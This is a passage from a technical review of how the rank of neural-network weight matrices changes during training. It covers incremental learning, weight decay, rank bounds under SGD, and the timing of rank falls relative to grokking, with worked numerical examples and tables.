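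The theorem assumes diagonal matrices, whose singular directions are fixed in advance, so the head only has to learn their strengths. An ordinary head also has to learn the directions, which is a difficult part of the problem. The theorem also holds the feed-forward layers fixed and does not cover ReLU or the Adam optimizer. It does not apply to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification and language modeling, because the weights may keep growing instead of settling at finite values.

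### The change in the weights gains rank

Boix-Adserà and colleagues then trained transformers without these restrictions. They used the Adam optimizer, cross-entropy loss and default initial weights, and trained every layer without weight decay. The tasks were image classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and language modeling with GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

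They measured the stable rank of the change in each product since the start of training, not of the product itself. This matters because default initial weights are far from zero. In their CIFAR models, WK and WQ are 512×128 matrices, and independent random entries would give WKWQᵀ a stable rank of about 41 before training. Subtracting the initial product removes this starting value.

The stable rank of the change rose gradually in all four tasks and stayed low compared with that of the initial product. Training with stochastic gradient descent on the two CIFAR tasks gave similar curves. The rank rose more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

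A gradual rise is weaker evidence than a staircase, but the plots could hide steps because each curve averages over all the heads in a layer. If eight heads each gained one direction at a different time, the average count of directions would rise in steps of one eighth. The CIFAR models have 48 heads and 96 products, and the theorem allows only one product to gain rank at a time, so even a true staircase could look smooth in the loss. The theory is therefore also hard to refute with averaged curves.

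The rank of the change in a weight matrix can also rise without any learning. A random rank-1 update has a stable rank of 1, but the sum of twenty independent ones of equal size in a 512×512 matrix has a stable rank above 10, because they point in different directions. A run with random updates of realistic size would show how much of the observed rise could occur without learning.

The initialization experiment is more informative. Boix-Adserà and colleagues multiplied the initial weights of a CIFAR-10 transformer by different factors, except those in the layer that converts image patches to tokens. With smaller initial weights, the singular values of the change emerged more clearly one after another, and the final stable rank was lower. The small-initialization theory predicts this pattern, but accumulated random updates would not obviously produce it.

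### Other layers and the InRank algorithm

In *InRank*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) independently studied the change in individual weight matrices. Their theorem covers a linear network with two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs, and initial singular directions that match the target's. Each singular value s(t) follows the logistic curve for two-factor networks, and the theorem describes its change, s(t) − s(0).

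They present this as removing the need for an infinitesimal start. Subtracting s(0) does make the growth of rank easier to measure from an ordinary start, but it only moves each curve down by a constant, so the rises overlap as much as before. Clear steps still require initial values far below the target values, a condition Zhao and colleagues mention.

Their experiments gave mixed results. In a two-layer network that classified images of clothing, the singular values of the change grew one after another under three standard initialization methods. The pattern was also clear in a simple recurrent network and in the feed-forward layers of a transformer. It was not clear in attention layers or in GRUs and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what they retain. In all of these, every singular value rose above zero.

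The attention result and that of Boix-Adserà and colleagues seem contradictory but could both be accurate, because one group measured the stable rank of a product of two matrices and the other measured every singular value of separate matrices. For example, if a change has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 0.5, all of them are clearly above zero and its effective rank is about 73, but its stable rank is only 1.25.

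The pattern also depended on the training settings. When Zhao and colleagues deepened the GRU from two layers to four and the LSTM from two to six, low-rank growth, a sign of incremental learning, appeared, but the networks generalized worse. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batches returned the GRU's generalization to normal but made the pattern unclear again.

The InRank algorithm builds rank growth into training. It freezes the initial matrix W0 and writes the current matrix as W0 + UV, where UV starts with a rank of 2. It adds directions to UV whenever the current ones explain too little of the variation among UV's leading singular values. In the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, most additions came early in training. These rank curves are not evidence about ordinary training because the algorithm only adds directions and never removes them.

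For the language-model comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran the algorithm for one epoch, replaced each whole matrix with a product of the selected rank, and continued training at that fixed rank. The next table compares the results with full-rank training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Full rank | Selected rank | Perplexity, full rank | Perplexity, selected rank |
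|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 254 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 286 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 312 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

The models could therefore perform well with a third or less of the available rank. Training at the selected rank from the start gave perplexities of 19.7, 20.5 and 20.8, so raising the rank gradually helped only slightly. The selected rank also depends partly on the threshold for the explained share. For GPT-2 small, lowering this threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced the rank from 254 to 152 and raised perplexity from 19.6 to 20.2.

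### Whole matrices usually lose effective rank

Measurements of whole weight matrices show the opposite trend. Yunis and colleagues tracked effective rank in four practical networks:

- VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10
- a UNet that generates handwritten digits by gradually removing noise
- an LSTM that transcribes speech
- a 12-layer transformer language model on Wikitext-103

Effective rank fell in nearly every matrix of all four networks, by different amounts in different layers. The large singular values grew faster than the small ones, which made their distribution less even. The curves did not show the sudden drop that the same researchers saw in grokking, but these networks also had no sudden shift from memorization to generalization that such a drop could mark.

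The large singular values grew faster, as in the linear theory, but the layers were not aligned as that theory assumes. Yunis and colleagues compared each layer's leading output directions with the corresponding input directions of the next layer. A value of 1 means that two directions coincide, while two random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 0.03 on average. They found no alignment at the start, and only a weak signal appeared among the leading directions before fading. The faster growth of the large singular values is therefore not enough to show that the linear mechanism caused the decline in rank.

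The choice of matrix also affects the measured rank. Yunis and colleagues flattened the weights of image filters into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per combination of input channel and position. In the transformer, they stacked the query, key and value matrices of all heads in a layer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues multiplied the key and query matrices within each head, so the two sets of rank values are not directly comparable.

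### How rank can rise in one measurement and fall in the other

The two trends can occur in the same network, because the random initial weights dominate the first reading of the whole matrix.

Suppose a 200×200 matrix starts with random entries of standard deviation 0.05. Training then adds directions of strength 10, 5, 2 and 1, one after another, and leaves the random part unchanged. The table uses the large-matrix formulas for a low-rank matrix in noise.

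| Quantity | Start | 10 learned | 10 and 5 | 10, 5 and 2 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of the change | – | 1 | 1.89 | 2.52 | 2.97 |
| Effective rank of the whole matrix | 161 | 142 | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| Stable rank of the change | – | 1 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| Stable rank of the whole matrix | 50 | 1.98 | 2.23 | 2.27 | 2.28 |

The effective rank of the whole matrix falls as the first two directions grow, because they take a larger share of the total strength. It then stays almost constant as the number of learned directions rises from two to four. Stable rank drops steeply when the first direction appears and then rises slightly. Neither whole-matrix curve would show four learning stages, although the change in the weights gained exactly one direction at each stage.

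For the same reason, high rank in a trained transformer is consistent with low-rank learning. Boix-Adserà and colleagues make this point about an earlier finding that trained transformer weights are not low-rank.

Weight decay complicates subtracting the initial matrix. Suppose it shrinks the random part to a tenth of its initial size while gradient updates maintain the four learned directions. The effective rank of the whole matrix drops from 137 to about 28. But the change since initialization contains the four directions minus nine tenths of the random start, so its effective rank rises above 130. A researcher who relied on this difference would greatly overestimate the number of directions the network had learned.

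Boix-Adserà and colleagues avoided this problem by training without weight decay. In a run with AdamW, a researcher can calculate the fraction of the initial weights that would remain under weight decay alone, and subtract that fraction of the initial matrix instead of all of it.

### A sharp change can come from the learning rate

VGG was an exception to the smooth curves that Yunis and colleagues found. Its effective rank changed sharply about halfway through training, which could easily be mistaken for a transition between learning stages. The researchers attributed the change to a tenfold cut in the learning rate, which fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 82 of 164 (an epoch is one pass through the data). They cut the rate tenfold again at epochs 120 and 160.

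Cutting the learning rate shortens every step and reduces the random fluctuations that come from using a different batch of examples each time. It also slows weight decay, because this optimizer multiplies the decay by the learning rate. With the VGG settings, decay alone would shrink an initial weight to about 4% of its starting value by epoch 82, then shrink what remains by only 14% by epoch 120. Faster removal of the initial weights therefore cannot explain the sharp change. Smaller fluctuations are a more plausible cause, but the timing alone does not prove this.

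Matching the rank curve to an accuracy curve would not show whether the sharp change in rank marks a learning stage, because accuracy also often jumps after a learning-rate cut, and the schedule could cause both changes. A better test would be to repeat the run with the cut at epoch 60. If the sharp change in rank also moved to epoch 60, its timing would reflect the schedule rather than a stage that the network reaches on its own.

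Smooth learning-rate schedules can also shape a rank curve. The LSTM's learning rate fell gradually to zero, and the transformer's to a tenth of its peak. Weights move less as the rate falls, so any rank measure tends to flatten near the end of such a run, whether or not the network has finished learning. Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained their image transformers with a learning rate that rose during the first 15 epochs and later decayed, so the timing of those models' gradual rank increase also depends partly on the schedule.

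*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, the 2026 thesis that extends this work, tests the learning rate and the initialization scale separately in a fully connected classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Across six initialization scales, from the default down to a thousandth of it, the thesis reports slightly stronger alignment between layers when the initial weights are smaller. This is the direction the linear theory predicts, but alignment is not the same as stepwise growth in rank, so the transformer experiment of Boix-Adserà and colleagues is the more direct test.

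The thesis compares learning rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, but their effect on alignment is unclear. According to the main text, alignment is strongest at 0.01, while according to the caption of the corresponding plot, it increases with the learning rate. These results do not support a general rule.

### Rank during language-model pretraining

The thesis also applies the analysis to Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. It covers four models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and compares a feed-forward layer common to all four. The singular values developed in broadly the same way at every size. Some grew much larger than others, and the spectrum contracted later in training. A smaller proportion of singular values became large in the 2.8-billion-parameter model than in the 410-million-parameter one. Adjacent layers aligned mainly in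 their single strongest direction, and this alignment appeared much later in the largest model.

Fully trained language models also tend to have low stable ranks. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) finds this in Phi-2 and GPT-J, with values that vary by layer and matrix type. Because these values describe the models after training, they don't show when the rank fell.

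*Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that the stable rank of the attention matrices dropped sharply at the start of pretraining on language and then gradually leveled off. In the worked example, stable rank likewise falls from 50 to about 2 when the first strong direction appears, then changes very little. An early drop in stable rank may therefore only mean that a few directions have become stronger than the random initial weights.

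Models that had first trained on symbolic data generally began language training with a lower stable rank. Their weights were no longer random, so comparing their later decline with that of a newly initialized model would be misleading. During training on formal logical derivations, stable rank fell throughout the symbolic stage in both the attention and feed-forward layers. With the other symbolic tasks, it fell only in the earliest steps and then stayed nearly constant. If the training settings were otherwise the same, this difference is evidence that the data influence the rank curve and that hyperparameters do not fully determine it.

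Effective rank and stable rank can level off before a learning stage ends. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) analyzes pretraining without weight decay and assumes that the norms of the query, key and value matrices keep growing while their gradients stay bounded. An update with a spectral norm of 0.01 is 1% of a matrix with a norm of 1, but only 0.1% of one with a norm of 10. As the matrices grow, each update therefore has less effect on the ratios between singular values. Under these assumptions, the distribution of singular values eventually stabilizes, even if the gradients don't vanish and the network is still learning.

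## How weight decay lowers rank

Because weight decay scales all singular values equally, the scale-free rank measures fall only when gradient updates rebuild some directions and let others fade.

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one training step changes a weight matrix to

W(t + 1) = (1 − ηλ)W(t) + ηG(t)

where G is the optimizer's update, which in plain gradient descent is the negative gradient. If the updates keep pushing a direction with constant strength g, each step adds ηg to its singular value σ and decay removes ηλσ. The two balance at σ = g/λ. For fixed pushes, doubling λ therefore halves every singular value and leaves their ratios alone.

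Weight decay changes the ratios between singular values when the gradient updates stop sustaining some of them. Suppose four singular values have settled at 10, 5, 2 and 1, and the updates stop sustaining the smallest. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, the usual settings in grokking experiments, that value halves every 693 steps while the others hold steady. The effective rank falls from 2.97 to 2.68 after two halvings and eventually to 2.52. The stable rank falls only from 1.30 to 1.29.

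Applying the rule repeatedly gives the matrix after T steps:

W(T) = (1 − ηλ)^T W(0) + η[G(T − 1) + (1 − ηλ)G(T − 2) + ...]

A trained matrix is a scaled-down copy of its initial weights plus a sum of updates, with older updates counting for less. At the grokking settings, an update made 1,000 steps ago counts for 37% as much as a new one.

### Forgetting the initial weights

Random initial weights spread over all directions, so a matrix loses effective rank as weight decay shrinks them, if the updates are concentrated in fewer directions. Mehendale and Chopra saw this in the first feed-forward matrix of their transformers, which is 128×512. Its effective rank fell steeply at first and settled near 60% of its initial value by about step 4,000, when decay had reduced the initial weights to 2% of their original size. A Gaussian matrix of this shape has an effective rank of about 124, so the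 plateau corresponds to roughly 74. With so little of the initial matrix left, that rank came mostly from updates made while the network was memorizing.

This early loss of rank does not depend on whether the network later groks. At step 5,000, before any of the transformers had generalized, Mehendale and Chopra counted the directions that account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The table lists their counts next to the share of the initial weights that would remain under weight decay alone.

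| Runs | Initial weights left at step 5,000 | Directions holding 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, never grok | 61% | 113 |
| Weight decay 0.3, never grok | 22% | 92 |
| Weight decay 1.0, never groks | 0.7% | 75 |
| Weight decay 1.0, grok later (29 runs) | 0.7% | 73.5 |

The count varies with the weight decay. At a decay of 1.0, the one run that never grokked had nearly the same count as the 29 that did. Mehendale and Chopra therefore start measuring the second fall in rank only at step 4,000.

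Lee's networks had the same learning rate and weight decay, so forgetting probably contributed to their early fall in stable rank from 256 to about 6 or 7, but we can't tell how much from the stable rank alone. The square layers started with 256 singular values of √2. If one of them had grown to 10 while the others stayed the same, the stable rank would have fallen to 1 + 255 × 2/100 = 6.1 without any decay. The effective rank would still have been about 249, so reporting both measures would have distinguished growth from decay.

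Shrinking the initial weights does not lower rank if the updates are also random. Lee also trained 512 networks with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to every step. In a direction that does not affect the loss, noise and decay balance when the weights have variance T/λ, where the temperature T sets the size of the noise. With T = 0.00003 and λ = 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.17, about twice that of the initial weights in the square layers. Decay therefore erases the initial weights over tens of thousands of steps, but the noise replaces them with larger random weights.

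### Small batches and a bound on rank

Weight decay also shrinks the contribution of older updates, so the weights depend mostly on recent ones, which can have limited rank. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) used this to derive a rank bound for stochastic gradient descent in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*.

A fully connected layer multiplies its input u by a weight matrix W. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is huᵀ, where h is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Every row of huᵀ is a multiple of uᵀ, so the matrix has rank at most 1. The gradient for a batch of B examples is the average of B such matrices, so its rank is at most B. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to many patches of an image, the limit is B times the number of patches per image.

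Let d be the fraction by which decay shrinks the weights at each step. Over the last n steps,

W(T) = (1 − d)^n W(T − n) + (the last n updates, faded by decay)

The bracketed part has rank at most Bn. The distance from W(T) to the nearest matrix of that rank is therefore at most the size of the first term, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. To bring it down to a fraction ε of the matrix's norm takes about ln(2/ε)/d steps, where the 2 allows for an earlier norm up to twice the present one. The matrix is then within a relative error of ε of one with rank at most

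r = B ln(2/ε)/d

Galanti and colleagues prove this for late training, provided the ratio of the norms at successive steps approaches 1. The result holds for any matrix norm. In the spectral norm, it means that the numerical rank with relative threshold ε is at most r.

The bound does not depend on the data, the initialization or the width of the layer, but it is usually far larger than the width. Galanti and colleagues showed that the bound can be informative by training a network 10,000 units wide with batches of 6 examples and d = 0.0016. For this network, it allows about 7,100 directions at ε = 0.3 and about 11,200 at ε = 0.1, which is more than the matrix has.

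The bound does not limit the rank in the grokking experiments. Mehendale and Chopra computed each gradient from all 2,822 training examples, and their matrix has only 128 rows, so a single update can have full rank. The same is true of Lee's experiments, which used 5,108 examples and layers 256 units wide. Smaller batches would not have made the bound useful, because with d = 0.001 and ε = 0.1 it is about 3,000 even for a batch of one example, well above the maximum possible rank of these matrices.

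The argument also depends on the optimizer. AdamW divides each entry of the update by that entry's typical gradient size, which can raise the update's rank. For example, a 2×2 matrix of ones has rank 1, but dividing the entries in its first row by 1 and 2, and those in its second row by 2 and 1, gives a matrix of rank 2.

Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They counted the singular values above a thousandth of the largest, σ1, in each layer and averaged the counts over the layers. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average. Without weight decay, batch size had almost no effect on it. They found similar trends in a multilayer perceptron, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer.

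These trends agree with the direction of the bound, but the bound is too loose to explain them. One of their settings has d = 0.00006. With ε matched to their threshold of 0.001, the bound is about 127,000 directions even for one example and one patch, far more than the 512 output channels in the widest layers of ResNet-18.

The decay of the initial weights would produce the same three trends. Every network trained for 500 epochs, so smaller batches meant more steps and more total decay. With d = 0.00006 and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, decay alone would leave 0.001% of the initial weights after 60 epochs at a batch size of 16, but 24% at a batch size of 128. An experimenter could separate the explanations by varying the batch size while holding the number of steps fixed.

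Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, derive a much smaller limit on rank for a two-layer ReLU network with one output. They assume that at the end of training the gradient, including the decay term, is zero for every possible batch of a given size. Swapping one example for another then cannot change the batch's average gradient, so every example must contribute the same gradient. With constant decay strength μ, the first weight matrix equals the negative of that shared gradient divided by μ. A single example's gradient has rank at most 1 in this network, so the matrix does too.

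This assumption is very restrictive. The rows of an example's gradient are all multiples of its input, so a nonzero matrix can satisfy the assumption exactly only if all the training inputs are multiples of a single vector. A second theorem allows batch gradients of size up to ε and shows that the matrix is then within 2Bε/μ of a rank-1 matrix. By the same reasoning, that distance can be small relative to the matrix only when the inputs are nearly parallel. The proof also does not cover full-batch training, because it requires swapping in examples from outside the batch.

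### Decay on two factors removes weak directions

For a single matrix W with target Y, minimizing half the squared error plus (λ/2) times the squared Frobenius norm of W shrinks each singular value σ of Y to σ/(1 + λ). The ratios between singular values stay the same, so effective rank doesn't change. Decay has a different effect when a network computes a product of two matrices.

Now write W = AB and apply decay to A and B. To produce a direction of strength s, the two factors need strengths a and b with ab = s. The penalty on them is (λ/2)(a² + b²), which is smallest when a = b and then equals λs. Over all directions, the cheapest penalty is λ times the sum of the singular values, or λ times the nuclear norm of W. Each singular value then minimizes

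½(σ − s)² + λs

The derivative is s − σ + λ, so the minimum is at s = σ − λ if that is positive and at zero otherwise:

s = max(σ − λ, 0)

Weight decay on the factors subtracts the same amount from every singular value instead of dividing them all by the same number. The next table applies the formula to targets of 10, 5, 2 and 1.

| λ | Singular values of W | Exact rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
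|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 5, 2, 1 | 4 | 2.97 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 9.5, 4.5, 1.5, 0.5 | 4 | 2.71 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 3 | 2.29 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 8, 3, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 7, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.70 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a single matrix and λ = 1, the singular values would be 5, 2.5, 1 and 0.5, and the effective rank would still be 2.97.

Decay on the factors also slows incremental learning. In the two-factor model that starts near zero, each singular value follows the same logistic curve as before, with σ replaced by σ − λ. From an initialization scale of 10⁻⁶, a decay of λ = 0.5 delays the halfway point of the weakest direction from time 6.9 to 13.1, but delays the strongest direction's only from 0.81 to 0.85. A direction whose σ is below λ never grows. The number of steps in the rank curve can therefore depend on the weight decay as well as the data.

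Each attention head of a transformer contains two products of this kind. Mehendale and Chopra created another by writing the first feed-forward matrix as AB, with an inner dimension of 128, large enough not to limit the product's rank. After training, the product had an effective rank of only 8–12. With the same weight decay, the ordinary matrix ended at about 30, roughly a quarter of its initial effective rank, so the factorization probably accounts for most of the difference. The formula is only a guide here because AdamW applies decay directly to the weights instead of minimizing a penalized loss.

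### Regularization strengths at which rank changes

In a two-layer linear network, the formula predicts that directions disappear one at a time as weight decay gets stronger. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, work out these transitions for linear networks of any depth. They vary the strength of weight decay and study the solutions at the end of training.

With one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of variance one, they obtain the same rule, max(σ − λ, 0). In their example, the target singular values are 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3. Above λ = 0.95, the network learns nothing. As λ falls past 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3, the exact rank rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3. Effective rank does not jump by one at these points, because each new singular value grows continuously from zero. At λ = 0.5, the learned network's nonzero singular values are 0.45 and 0.05, and its effective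 rank is 1.38.

Deeper networks change abruptly. In a balanced network with L layers, a direction of strength s needs a strength of s^(1/L) in each layer, so it minimizes

½(σ − s)² + (λL/2)s^(2/L)

With three layers, the penalty rises infinitely steeply from s = 0, so zero is always a local minimum. If decay is weak enough, there is a second local minimum at a positive strength. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, derive the value of λ above which the second minimum disappears, which for three layers is 3(σ/4)^(4/3). Zero becomes the better solution at a lower value, (σ/2)^(4/3), where the learned strength at the second minimum is half its target.

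| Target σ | Two layers: λ at which the direction vanishes | Three layers: λ at which zero becomes better | Three layers: λ above which only zero remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.55 | 10.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.39 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

For the best three-layer solution, effective rank falls abruptly, but by less than one. As λ rises past 1.00, the strength of the direction with target 2 drops from 1 to zero, and the effective rank falls from 2.29 to 1.87.

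When both minima exist, the rank of the trained network depends on where training started. In a three-factor network, a direction can grow from a small strength s only if (σ − s)s^(1/3) exceeds λ, which near zero means that s must be above about (λ/σ)³. If s starts at 10⁻⁶, a decay above about 0.01 prevents a direction with target strength 1 from growing. A decay above about 0.1 would prevent all four directions in the example from growing, although the table shows that, once learned, all four can persist under much stronger decay.

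Random noise can move a network out of the lower-rank minimum. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer linear network with target singular values of 0.9 and 0.8. From random weights, it reached rank 2 within about 10 epochs. When they started it at rank 1, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then jumped to rank 2. In further runs with a fixed batch size, the logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in the inverse learning rate (R² = 0.991), as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts. The paper's text and caption give different regularization strengths for the main experiment (0.32 and 0.03), so its delay is hard to compare with the formulas.

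Ersoy and Wiesner propose this escape as an explanation of grokking. In a version with only 25 training examples, test error fell sharply after about 1,500 epochs, when the network moved from rank 1 to rank 2. This only partly resembles grokking in the transformers trained on modular addition. The linear network cannot memorize its noisy training data, and its rank rises when it generalizes, whereas the transformers' effective rank falls. The transformers are also trained with full-batch gradients, so they lack the batch noise that drives the escape.

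### Varying decay in practical networks

Yunis and colleagues tested weight decay in the four practical networks whose effective rank they had tracked. They trained VGG with decay values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the UNet, LSTM and transformer with 0, 0.1, 1 and 10. Stronger decay lowered effective rank in all four. They plot the results but give no numbers for comparing the size of the effect across networks.

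They suggest that decay lets a network drop directions that contribute little to the task. To support this, they deleted half of the singular directions from every matrix except the final layer's, without retraining. Performance stayed close to the full network's when they deleted the weaker half, but not when they deleted the stronger half. This makes selective rebuilding plausible, but stronger decay in the sweep would also lower rank by removing more of the initial weights.

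In the transformer, strong weight decay also aligned the leading directions of consecutive layers, even across nonlinear functions. The other three networks showed no comparable effect. In linear networks, weight decay balances neighbouring layers, which makes them share singular directions. It is unclear why only the transformer came close to this pattern.

Too much decay made the weights collapse towards zero, and the threshold varied between networks. Yunis and colleagues suggest that the optimizer may be responsible, since VGG used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and the others used AdamW. Learning rates also matter. At VGG's initial rate of 0.1, a decay of 0.1 shrinks the weights by at least 1% per step, ten times the shrinkage in the grokking transformers.

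Mehendale and Chopra trained a single-hidden-layer network with cross-entropy and a learning rate of 0.01. At weight decay values of 0.3 and 1.0, the weights shrank almost to zero, the effective rank of the first matrix fell to 1.0, and test accuracy stayed at 1%, the level of guessing. Milder increases in decay kept the effective rank up. Shrinkage alone could not have reduced the effective rank to 1, so the updates must have sustained one direction longer than the rest. An effective rank of 1 therefore does not imply that the network has learned a simple solution. A researcher should check the norm of the matrix and the training accuracy before interpreting it.

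### How decay keeps a network learning after memorization

If a network fitted its training data perfectly under squared error, the gradients would vanish and decay would shrink all directions equally. But decay prevents a perfect fit, so some error remains and rank can keep changing. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) use this error to connect weight decay with feature learning, the gradual change in what a network's units respond to.

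Their theory concerns the neural tangent kernel, a matrix K that describes how a training step aimed at one output changes all the others. A direction with a large eigenvalue Λ is a pattern of outputs that the network can adjust quickly. The theory assumes squared error, an L2 penalty, and a homogeneous network, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^D. If the kernel stays fixed while the network fits its training data, the fraction of the target that remains unlearned in each direction is

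Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, D = 2. With λ = 0.01, the remaining error is about 2% of the target in a direction with Λ = 1, but 50% in a direction with Λ = 0.02. The network can still classify every training example correctly, because classification only requires the correct class to have the largest output.

The remaining error then changes the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow one wave-like direction that the correct solution to modular addition needs. They assume that it hardly interacts with the others and that correcting its error strengthens it at a constant rate a. Once the error has settled for the current Λ,

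dΛ/dt = 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ)

where y is the size of the target in that direction. The first term comes from the remaining error and strengthens the direction, while the second is the direct effect of decay. Because 2λ multiplies the whole expression, weak decay makes this growth slow, and the number of training steps it needs is proportional to 1/(ηλ).

Strong decay limits how far the direction can grow. The direction's final strength is −λ + √(λ² + ay). With ay = 1, this is 0.99 at λ = 0.01 but 0.41 at λ = 1. If the network needed a strength of 0.5 to answer the test sums, it could grok only with λ below 0.75, and grokking would take longer and longer as λ approached that value.

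Pracher and colleagues tested the theory by training 7,560 single-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 23, using a grid of learning rates η and decay strengths λ. Networks with a small product ηλ memorized the training data but did not generalize within 24,000 steps, and those with very strong decay failed to generalize or even to fit the training data. Among the networks that grokked, the number of steps before test accuracy reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). A grid of 1,890 transformers showed the same scaling for the step at which test accuracy reached 80%, although transformers are not homogeneous.

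The scaling alone does not confirm that feature learning causes grokking, because linear models with fixed features can have the same delay, as Pracher and colleagues note. Their more direct evidence comes from a network trained on addition modulo 97. Its kernel developed stronger wave patterns between steps 3,000 and 20,000, largely after the network had fitted its training examples.

The single-hidden-layer network of Mehendale and Chopra is a difficult case for the theory. It is homogeneous and uses squared error, but it groks at about step 12,700 without weight decay and at about step 13,400 with a decay of 0.1. It finished memorizing only at about step 9,100, so the theory's slow stage after fitting may not control when grokking begins. It also uses AdamW instead of an L2 penalty.

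The theory suggests why rank and generalization change together when an experimenter varies the weight decay. The initial weights fade over about 1/(ηλ) steps, and the growth that leads to generalization takes a time proportional to the same quantity. Halving the decay would therefore delay both, even if neither influenced the other. The theory does not predict the rank of the weight matrices, because the eigenvalues of the kernel are not the singular values of the weights.

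## When rank falls relative to grokking

If a fall in rank marks grokking, it should come when test accuracy rises. Yunis and colleagues reported that the validation loss (the loss on held-out examples) dropped just as low-rank weights appeared throughout the network. Later studies timed the changes in rank more precisely, placing them anywhere from about 2,000 steps before the onset of grokking to tens of thousands of steps after it.

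### The claim that the two coincide

Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition under four combinations of training data and weight decay.

| Training data | Weight decay | Generalization | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the table | 0 | None during training | Stays high |
| 30% | 1.0 | Sudden, long after memorization | Falls as validation loss drops |
| 70% | 0 | Gradual | Low |
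| 90% | 0 | Without a long delay | Low from early in training |

Rank was low in the three conditions that generalized and high in the one that did not. This is good evidence of an association but weaker evidence about timing. The first two conditions differ in weight decay, which can lower rank on its own. With 90% of the data, rank was low almost from the start, so there was no separate fall whose timing could be measured.

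Averaging also hides short delays. Yunis and colleagues averaged each curve over three random seeds, which generalized at noticeably different times. Suppose three runs generalize at steps 8,000, 12,000 and 18,000, and rank falls 1,000 steps later in each. Average accuracy then rises in three stages between about steps 8,000 and 18,000, and average rank falls in three stages between about steps 9,000 and 19,000. The 1,000-step delay would be hard to see.

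The experiment separates rank from the size of the weights. The network trained on 90% of the data and the grokked network both generalized with a low effective rank, but the first had a much larger norm. Many of its singular values were above 1, while most of the grokked network's were near zero. Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might generalize too.

### Dating the fall in each run

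Mehendale and Chopra dated the events separately in every run. Their transformer has one layer, four attention heads, 128-dimensional token vectors and a feed-forward layer of 512 ReLU units. It reads two numbers followed by an equals sign, where it gives its answer. They trained it for 25,000 steps on 30% of the addition table modulo 97, using cross-entropy and AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0, and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. They chose their timing measure using 15 seeds, then trained 15 more to check it. Of the 30 runs, 29 grokked.

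They dated the second fall in the effective rank of the first feed-forward matrix, the one that follows the early loss of the initial weights. They smoothed the curve over five checkpoints and found the step at which it fell fastest. On artificial curves, this method dated a gradual fall correctly and a sudden one 500 steps too early, so it is more likely to understate a delay than overstate it.

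Rank fell most steeply an average of 905 steps after the onset of grokking, with a standard deviation of 506. The average delay was 964 steps in the first set of seeds and 850 in the second. Every run had memorized its training data by step 250, but the steepest fall moved with the onset of grokking from step 6,500 to step 21,000 (r = 0.99). A run that grokked 1,000 steps later had its steepest fall about 1,020 steps later, so the fall is tied to grokking and not to memorization.

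Weight decay cannot explain these differences between runs, because runs with the same weight decay still differed after the same number of steps. At step 10,000, 12 of the runs had passed their onset and 17 had not. On average, 43 directions held 99% of the sum of squared singular values in the first group, compared with 77 in the second.

Effective rank starts to fall before the onset of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra dated the start of the fall to the first checkpoint of a continuous decline at least a fifth as fast as the steepest part. This came 1,888 steps before the onset on average, when test accuracy was about 34%. Accuracy had already reached 10% by the start of the fall in 28 of the 29 runs, compared with about 1% for guessing. Three of those 28 runs had reached 10% in a brief fluctuation at step 500, so the comparison is not very informative for them, but without them the count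 is still 25 of 26. A slower decline could have begun earlier, because the rule ignores anything below about 2 units of effective rank per 1,000 steps.

About 37% of the second fall in rank was complete by the onset. "Coincides" fairly describes what an ordinary plot for this transformer would show, since 900 steps take up less than 4% of a 25,000-step axis. The order still matters for explaining grokking, because the network already answers at least 95% of the test sums correctly when its rank is falling fastest.

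### A network that generalizes before its rank falls

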